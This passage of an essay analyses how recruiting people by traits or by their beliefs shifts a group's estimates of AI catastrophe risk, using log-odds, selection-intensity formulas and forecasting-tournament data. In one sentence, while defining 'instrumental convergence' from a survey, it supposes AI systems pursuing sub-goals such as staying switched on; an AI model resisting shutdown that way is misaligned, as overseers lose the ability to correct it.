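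So the shift in the average estimate is *r* × *i* × SD(Y).

Aitken (1934), in *Note on Selection from a Multivariate Normal Population*, derives the same result for normal distributions and credits Karl Pearson with solving the general problem. Animal and plant breeders also use the result and call *i* the selection intensity. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives its value as 2.06 for choosing the top 5% and 1.27 for choosing the top 25%. Breeders must also estimate how much of the change the next generation will inherit. Recruitment involves no next generation, so only what Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, calls the "within-generation" change matters.

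### Why log-odds?

The formula works badly on percentages. AI researchers' estimates average 16.2% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and a bell curve with those values would put about a quarter of the researchers below 0%. Percentages also hide large differences near zero. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds about as many percentage points as moving from 50% to 51%, but the first change multiplies the estimate by ten and the second barely alters it.

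Log-odds avoid both problems. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which for a 5% chance are 5 to 95. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 5% chance has −2.94, and a 0.12% chance has −6.72. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and adding one unit always multiplies the odds by 2.72. The same shift in log-odds changes a probability by more percentage points when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0%. Adding 0.62 units takes 50% to 65%, 5% to 8.9%, and 0.12% to only 0.22%.

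### An illustrative example

Suppose people's estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of people would then estimate between 1.2% and 19%. If a group consists of the top 5% on a trait that correlates at 0.2 with the estimate, its average log-odds are higher than the population's by 0.2 × 2.06 × 1.5 = 0.62, which corresponds to an estimate of 8.9%.

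The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, but one can be calculated from published estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. If the log-odds of their answers follow a bell curve, the top of that range is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. In log-odds, 70% is 3.79 units above 5%, so the standard deviation is about 2.3.

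This calculation uses only the upper half of the distribution, because an estimate of exactly 0% has no log-odds. A bell curve centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 log-odds units still fits the data well. It implies an average estimate of 15.5% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, close to the actual 16.2% and 23. A standard deviation of 1.5 units would imply an average of only about 10%. The 2.3-unit curve also puts the bottom 5% of researchers below 0.12%, which many people would round to zero.

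The table shows where the centre moves from 5% when a group consists of the top 5% on the trait.

| Correlation between trait and estimate | Centre, if SD is 1.5 | Centre, if SD is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 18% |
| 1 (choosing directly on the estimate) | 54% | 86% |

With the larger SD, a correlation of −0.2 would lower the group's central estimate from 5% to 2%, so selection could also make a group less worried than the population.

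Some of the researchers' spread must be noise, since people who rarely think about a question may give a different number next week. The calculation still works if the correlation and the standard deviation come from the same kind of answers, because noise makes the standard deviation larger and the correlation smaller by the same factor, leaving their product unchanged. For example, if people's settled views had an SD of 1.5 and correlated at 0.2 with a trait, noisy answers with an SD of 2.3 would correlate with it at only 0.13, and both pairs of numbers would give the same shift. The right-hand column is therefore the one to use for a correlation that comes straight from a survey.

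A better reason to distrust the 2.3 is that it describes AI researchers. Effective altruism recruits mainly students and graduates from many fields, whose estimates could vary either more or less than the researchers' do.

### Using the gaps among effective altruists

EAs scored 1.09 standard deviations above the American sample on expansive altruism and 1.45 above it on effectiveness-focus. Because EAs are not just the top 5% on one trait, these gaps can replace the 2.06 standard deviations by which that top 5% exceeds the average. The calculation then assumes that each scale correlates at 0.2 with the AI catastrophe estimate.

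Aitken's general solution covers selection on several characteristics at once. Because both scales correlate at 0.2 with the estimate, it divides each correlation by 1 plus the correlation between the scales, which is 0.23. Each scale then contributes 0.2 / 1.23 = 0.163 per standard deviation, and the total shift is 0.163 × (1.09 + 1.45) = 0.41 standard deviations. Adding 0.2 × 1.09 and 0.2 × 1.45 would overstate the shift at 0.51, because that sum counts twice what both scales predict about the estimate.

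That matches the shift from choosing the top 5% on a single trait, so the centre again moves from 5% to about 9% with the smaller SD and 12% with the larger one.

Selection would explain only part of this, since initial attraction to the movement's ideas seems to account for a gap of only about 0.8 standard deviations on each scale. Gaps of that size would move the centre of the group's estimates to about 7% or 9%.

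Other traits could add to the shift. Five unrelated traits, each one standard deviation higher among members and each correlated at 0.1 with the estimate, would together shift it by half a standard deviation. With the larger SD, that would move the central estimate from 5% to 14%. But the traits that distinguish EAs overlap. Impartial beneficence, for instance, correlates at 0.62 with expansive altruism, so adding it to the calculation would change little.

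### How does that compare with real disagreements?

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its 2022 forecasting tournament with a smaller project on AI, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median skeptic gave 0.12%, a difference of 5.3 in log-odds.

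The 0.62-unit shift is about 12% of that gap, and the 0.95-unit shift from the larger SD is about 18%. Even if the concerned participants had come from the top 5% on a trait and the skeptics from the bottom 5%, a correlation of 0.2 would separate them by only 1.9 units, a bit more than a third of the gap. Producing the whole gap this way would take a correlation of about 0.56. The strongest correlation Caviola and colleagues found between either of their two traits and newcomers' reactions to effective altruism was 0.49.

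The comparison is slightly biased against the trait explanation, because the project recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other EAs suggested the concerned participants. Two groups chosen for their disagreement will be further apart than two groups that recruited members for other reasons.

Still, choosing people by a trait with a correlation of 0.2 could open a gap of 0.6 to 0.95 units, about as much as the project closed in eight weeks of discussion. The camps started 5.8 units apart, at 25% and 0.10%, and ended about half a unit closer. Many participants didn't attribute even that change to the arguments.

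The institute noticed hints of personality differences. Skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. Nobody measured either trait, and superforecasters may simply be used to working the way the skeptics did.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, a difference of 0.44 units. A trait that made people more pessimistic about AI in general should have produced a large gap on this question too, so the gap over the shorter period seems to have more to do with how fast people expect things to change.

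### Choosing on the estimate itself

The last row of the table has the largest numbers by far. If people join a group *because* they think an AI catastrophe is likely, the correlation is 1, and selection doesn't need to be strict to have a large effect.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median answer before anyone spoke was between 40% and 60%. To get from 5% to 50% through a trait with a correlation of 0.2, the audience would have had to average 6.4 standard deviations above the mean on that trait, which is implausible. But on the bell curve above, the most worried quarter of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey would have a median of about 43%. An audience of ordinary people who already took the danger seriously could easily have a median in the same range.

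The effect of selection on a field's estimates depends mostly on whether people join it for their beliefs or for their traits. An AI safety group probably selects on both. For example, readiness to join might correlate at 0.6 with a trait and at 0.5 with the risk estimate, while the trait and the estimate correlate at 0.2 in the public. If the readiest 5% join, members will average 1.24 standard deviations above the public on the trait and 1.03 above it on the estimate. A prediction based only on the trait gap and the 0.2 correlation would be a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, about a quarter of the actual shift.

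### Why the correlation fades inside the group

As with Yale's applicants, correlations shrink among people chosen for a trait because they vary less on it. In an example from *Direct Selection*, the correlation between the SAT and another American college admissions test falls from 0.66 among everyone who took both to 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

Among the top 5% on a trait, the standard deviation is only about 0.37 of the population's. The standard correction, set out in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, converts a correlation inside a selected group into the population's. Run backwards, it gives the correlation inside the group:

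*r* inside = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Here *u* is the group's standard deviation divided by the population's. With *r* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.37, the correlation inside the group is 0.08.

A study needs about 195 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and nearly 1,400 to have the same chance with a correlation of 0.08. A survey of 226 members would detect the smaller correlation only about one time in five, so a null result from it is very weak evidence about whether the trait raises estimates in the public.

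Actual EAs vary more than this. Their standard deviations were 0.9 on expansive altruism and 0.8 on effectiveness-focus, compared with 1.1 on both for the American sample. With those values, a correlation of 0.2 in the public would fall to about 0.16 among EAs for expansive altruism and 0.15 for effectiveness-focus. A survey of roughly 300 to 350 EAs could detect correlations of that size. The correlation would fall further in a narrower group, such as people who work full time on AI risk.

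The distortion is also worse when people join partly because of their estimates. In the example with readiness to join, the trait and the estimate have a correlation of 0.2 in the public, but Aitken's formulas give −0.08 among members. People who are low on the trait are ready to join mainly if their estimates are high, which lowers the correlation among members. *Sign changes when correcting range restriction* gives numerical examples in which correcting for selection reverses a correlation's sign. Surveys of members can therefore get even the direction of the correlation in the public wrong, and the accuracy of any correction depends on how well one knows how people were selected.

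### Filters on top of filters

People usually pass several filters on the way into a field, such as hearing about it, liking it, applying for a course, getting in, and staying. *A further note on multivariate selection* (Aitken, 1936) shows that successive rounds of selection on the same characteristics are equivalent to a single round with the same end result. If a course takes the top quarter of applicants on a trait and an employer hires the top fifth of those, the employees are the top 5% of applicants and average 2.06 standard deviations above the applicants' mean. Adding the separate effects of the two rounds, 1.27 and 1.40, would overstate this as 2.67.

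Real filters also select for a trait much less strongly than their acceptance rates suggest, because selectors can't measure the trait directly. If an application score correlates at 0.5 with the trait, accepting the top 5% of scores produces a group whose average on the trait is only 1.03 standard deviations above the average for all applicants.

The movement as a whole is also only partly selected on expansive altruism. EAs average 1.09 standard deviations above the public on this trait, because most high scorers are not EAs. If one American in 10,000 were an EA, and EAs were exactly the most altruistic people in the country, the gap would be about 4 standard deviations. The current scale can't register a gap that large, since its highest score, 7, is only 2.4 standard deviations above the public's average.

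A selection estimate based on measured gaps, like the calculation for the two scales, already includes the effect of every filter, so we don't need to know how many filters there were or how strict each was.

### When the bell curve is wrong

Pearson noted that the selection formulas hold "far beyond the range of the Gaussian distribution", but they still need the average of Y to rise in a straight line with X. If people at both extremes of a trait gave high estimates, the correlation could be zero, yet choosing the top 5% on the trait would raise the group's average estimate. Aitken's 1936 claim to have proved the formulas for any distribution therefore goes too far.

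Need for cognition could plausibly make no difference to most people's estimates, while the top 5% read long arguments about AI and end up one log-odds unit more worried than everyone else. With a total SD of 2.3, the correlation in the public would then be only 0.04, which almost any survey would miss. The formula would predict a shift of 0.21 units from choosing the top 5%, but the actual shift would be 0.95. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes the same problem in breeding. When the relationship is curved, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages, because the parents' spread also matters. Researchers could check for this by plotting average estimates at each level of a trait instead of reporting only a correlation.

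A curved relationship can also make the formula overstate the effect of strict selection. This would happen if worry rose with reflectiveness up to a moderate level and then stopped rising.

Skewed estimates cause a different problem, mostly in reporting, because a few very high estimates pull the average above the median. With a correlation of 0.2 and an SD of 2.3, selecting the top 5% on the trait moves the median from 5% to 12% and the average from 15.5% to about 24%. Comparing one group's median with another group's average would therefore show a large difference that selection didn't cause.

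The estimates may have more than one peak. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the beliefs of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Safety researchers were less inclined than academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, or 1.4 standard deviations. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

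If the clusters are real, selection might change how many people are in each camp without changing views within a camp. Suppose 60% of a population estimates the risk at 1% and 40% estimates it at 30%. If selection raises the second group's share to 55%, the average log-odds rise by only 0.56, about as much as in the example with an SD of 1.5, but the median jumps from 1% to 30%. Selection on a trait only weakly related to the estimate could therefore make a field's median very different from that of the population it recruits from.

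## Would a shift caused by selection be independent of the evidence?

Probably only in part. A trait can raise a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in three ways:

- It can lead them to read more of the arguments. Someone who enjoys effortful thinking may finish a hundred-page report on AI risk that most people would put down after two.
- It can change how well or how charitably they weigh the arguments. A reflective reader may catch an error, and a generous one may repair a weak argument instead of dismissing it.
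- It can work through values or mood. Someone who cares a lot about future people may dread extinction so much that it starts to feel likely, though how bad an event would be has no bearing on whether it will happen.

Only the effect of values and mood is clearly independent of the evidence. If members of a group have high estimates because they have read more, outsiders have reason to take those estimates more seriously, at least if the reading covered both sides. Differences in judgment could make estimates more or less reliable, since the patience that lets someone follow a six-step argument may also lead them to trust it too much.

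To tell these apart, researchers could check whether the trait still predicts the estimate among people with the same information. Suppose that expansive altruism correlates at 0.3 with how much people have read about AI risk, and that reading correlates at 0.4 with their estimates. If reading is the only link, expansive altruism and the estimate will correlate at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the correlation will vanish among people who have read equally much. If they actually correlate at 0.20, some of the correlation will remain:

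(0.20 − 0.12) / √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.09

A study would need nearly 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a remainder that small. It would also need a good measure of reading, because if reading were the only link but the questions about it had a reliability of 0.6, the study would still find a spurious remainder of about 0.05. A genuine remainder could come from better judgment, worse judgment or mood, so researchers would have to check whether high scorers make more accurate predictions.

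Nobody seems to have run this test, or even published the simple correlation between these traits and estimates of AI risk.

### Eight weeks with the same arguments

The nearest substitute is the 2023 project that brought together skeptics and people concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe trying to give both groups the same information in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

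At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. Yet the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five skeptics had raised their estimates and four had lowered them.

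So unequal access to arguments explains little of the gap, though it may explain some. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary noticed that the skeptics' list left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. People can also recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

The omitted point matters because skeptics tended to consider what must go wrong for disaster to happen, while concerned participants tended to consider what must go right for people to survive. If disaster requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%. Skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after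 humans arrived. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, skeptics also tend to see the world as more resilient to catastrophe.

These are differences in how people weigh evidence, and it is hard to call either side's habits irrational. Mood explains the results less well, since the median skeptic put the chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100 at 4%, and the median concerned participant put it at 2%. Many skeptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

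The concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments could still be a bias. One forum commenter suggested asking whether they trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, while their opponents can point to the historical record. Both explanations are plausible, and the project can't distinguish between them because it covered only one subject.

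### Which group is the selected one?

If a club admitted only people who think an AI catastrophe is at least 10% likely, its average estimate would be at least 10% whether the evidence for danger was strong, weak or nonexistent, so an outsider would learn nothing about AI from the average. The AI safety field has no such rule, but people who think the risk is negligible rarely apply to work in it. This is the main argument for treating a community's high estimates as weak evidence of risk.

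Incentives strengthen the case. The commenter who suspected a bias pointed out that if people in AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories about saving the world give their lives meaning. A superforecaster loses very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The incentives do differ, but people with a public reputation for sober prediction also have something to lose by announcing that the world may end.

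Members of a community also influence each other, so their estimates are not independent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how much they would change their estimates if various things happened by 2030, then calculated the average change to expect from learning whether each one happened. They expressed this change as a percentage of the change expected from learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

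| Event by 2030 | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters change their minds | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers change their minds | 0% | 2.43% |

For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably assume that people whose reasoning they trust must have seen good evidence, rather than copy their peers. But each side mainly trusts people who already reason as it does, which makes it hard for either side to find out if its shared way of reasoning is wrong.

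However, selection can also improve a group's judgment. A chess club's opinion of a position is no less credible because only people who enjoy chess joined. Effective altruists did about half a standard deviation better than the public on reasoning problems, and a field that attracts people who like checking arguments may well be better at judging them. If so, part of the shift from recruiting reflective people is a move towards the truth, whichever direction that is.

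Superforecasters are known for reflective, open-minded thinking, yet they mostly gave low estimates of existential risk. An advocate of discounting therefore can't claim that reflective people automatically become alarmed, and a defender of the field can't claim that they come to agree with it. Reflection might still raise estimates somewhat, because superforecasters differ from the public in other ways that could lower theirs.

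Superforecasters earn their title by scoring well in forecasting tournaments. In one large tournament, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things change little over such periods, so the scoring favors people who expect little change. Selection may therefore favor superforecasters who tend to expect continuity, just as it may favor AI safety researchers who tend to expect disruption.

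The skeptics in the 2023 project had passed a further filter, since Rosenberg and colleagues recruited them from people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. They likewise chose concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. In the full tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. That is a gap of 2.1 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 at the end of the 2023 project. So roughly 60% of the disagreement in the project probably came from picking people for their estimates. (The comparison is rough because the project's question also covered a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

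Good forecasters don't all give low estimates of the risk from AI either. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published some of its members' reasoning about possible precursors of existential risk. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't. Together these imply a 40% chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). A million deaths is very far from extinction, and the figure includes wars fought with AI, so it does not conflict with the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction.

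### Who has predicted AI better so far?

If selection had given one group better judges, that group should make better predictions on questions whose answers can be checked. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. Three are standard tests for language models, covering competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY).

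| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favors the experts' expectations over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than either group expected, so the fair figure could be as low as 3 to 1. Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as a reason to track which kinds of forecaster predict AI best.

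Expecting rapid change didn't make the experts more accurate on every question. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. An outsider therefore can't settle the argument by comparing overall records. A record on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four results that all depend on one surprise are too few to rank individual forecasters.

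Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap by about half. The median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

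We would expect this if visible progress persuades superforecasters more than arguments do, as the skeptics in the 2023 project said it would. But people can agree about AI's power and still disagree about its danger. In that project, both groups already thought AI would probably exceed people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned). In the 2026 panel, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

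Superforecasters also think AI could do serious harm. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, they gave a median 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median was 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

The same survey shows how much the results depend on whom an organizer counts as an expert. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. In 2026, the panel's median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Even the 10% is below the 2022 estimate, which assumed nothing about speed, although AI had since advanced faster than the 2022 experts expected. People may have become more confident about managing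 the risk, but the panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, and the change in membership probably explains a lot of the drop.

### Does learning about the risk raise concern?

If traits work partly by leading people to read more, reading has to affect people's estimates. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* seems to support this. It asked how well participants knew the term "instrumental convergence", which means that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (*r* = −0.23, or about 5% of the variance).

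Either learning or selection could produce this correlation, since an engineer may become concerned after hearing the argument, or may have looked it up because they were already concerned. Field's other comparisons are ambiguous in the same way. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts.

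Safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. All their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements, which would make them about 8% of the sample. They scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on the belief that people overstate the risks. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess but not an extreme one, the correlation across the whole sample would be 0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.21 in size, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. People who take a job in AI safety learn its vocabulary, and they usually take the job because they are already concerned.

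Field also ran an experiment, which could in principle separate learning from selection. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Views hardly changed after any of them. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations. The experiment is evidence that a short text doesn't convert experts, but it is very weak evidence about what happens to someone who reads for a year.

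About 10% of the people Field invited took part. If concerned experts who knew the literature and unconcerned experts who didn't were both especially keen to answer, the correlation would be stronger in the survey than among AI experts in general.

### How should an outsider discount a group's average?

Suppose Maya knows little about AI and hears that a group's central estimate of an AI catastrophe is 20%. How she should use this number depends on how people got into the group.

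If the group recruited people for a trait, she can subtract the shift that the trait would cause, but only the part unrelated to evidence. The larger shift calculated earlier was 0.95 in log-odds, for the top 5% on a trait that correlates at 0.2 with the estimate. If the whole shift comes from mood, she should reduce 20% to about 9%. If half comes from members' wider reading or better judgment, she should reduce it only to about 13%. In log-odds, both results are much closer to 20% than to the skeptics' 0.12%, so a discount for traits of this strength can't turn the concerned group's view into the skeptics'.

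If people joined because of their estimates, subtraction won't help. Suppose 1,000 people examine the arguments, and 20 are convinced if the arguments are poor, but 400 if they are good. In both cases, the convinced people's average estimate might be 20%. Maya can't tell from this average which case she is in, but she could if she knew how many people had examined the arguments and remained unconvinced. Better still, she could look at surveys that chose people for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues qualified by publishing research, and their median estimate was 5%. That survey has its own problems, since many participants had thought little about the question, and some researchers no doubt ignored the invitation because the subject bored them.

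Maya should also give little weight to the size of the group. If members' errors correlate at ρ, then *n* members provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 11 members are equivalent to 1.8 independent people and 1,000 members to 2. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but that benefit depends on people making different mistakes. A second group that recruits differently would be far more useful to her than another thousand members of the same one.

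She then has to apply the same discounts to the skeptics. Superforecasters probably share a tendency to expect continuity, so 80 of them also count as many fewer than 80 independent judges. The 11 skeptics in the 2023 project were in the skeptical group because their estimates were low.

How she combines the two groups' estimates matters more than any of these corrections. If she thinks both groups are reading the same evidence with errors in opposite directions, she should average their log-odds, which combines 20% and 0.12% into 1.7%. The 2022 medians for extinction, 3% and 0.38%, would give 1.1%, so this method is fairly insensitive to how extreme the two groups are. If she instead thinks that one group understands the situation and the other doesn't, she should average the probabilities, weighted by her trust in each group. With equal trust, 20% and 0.12% give about 10%. Even if she thinks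 there is only a one in ten chance that the concerned group is the one that understands, she gets 2.1%, almost 18 times the skeptics' estimate.
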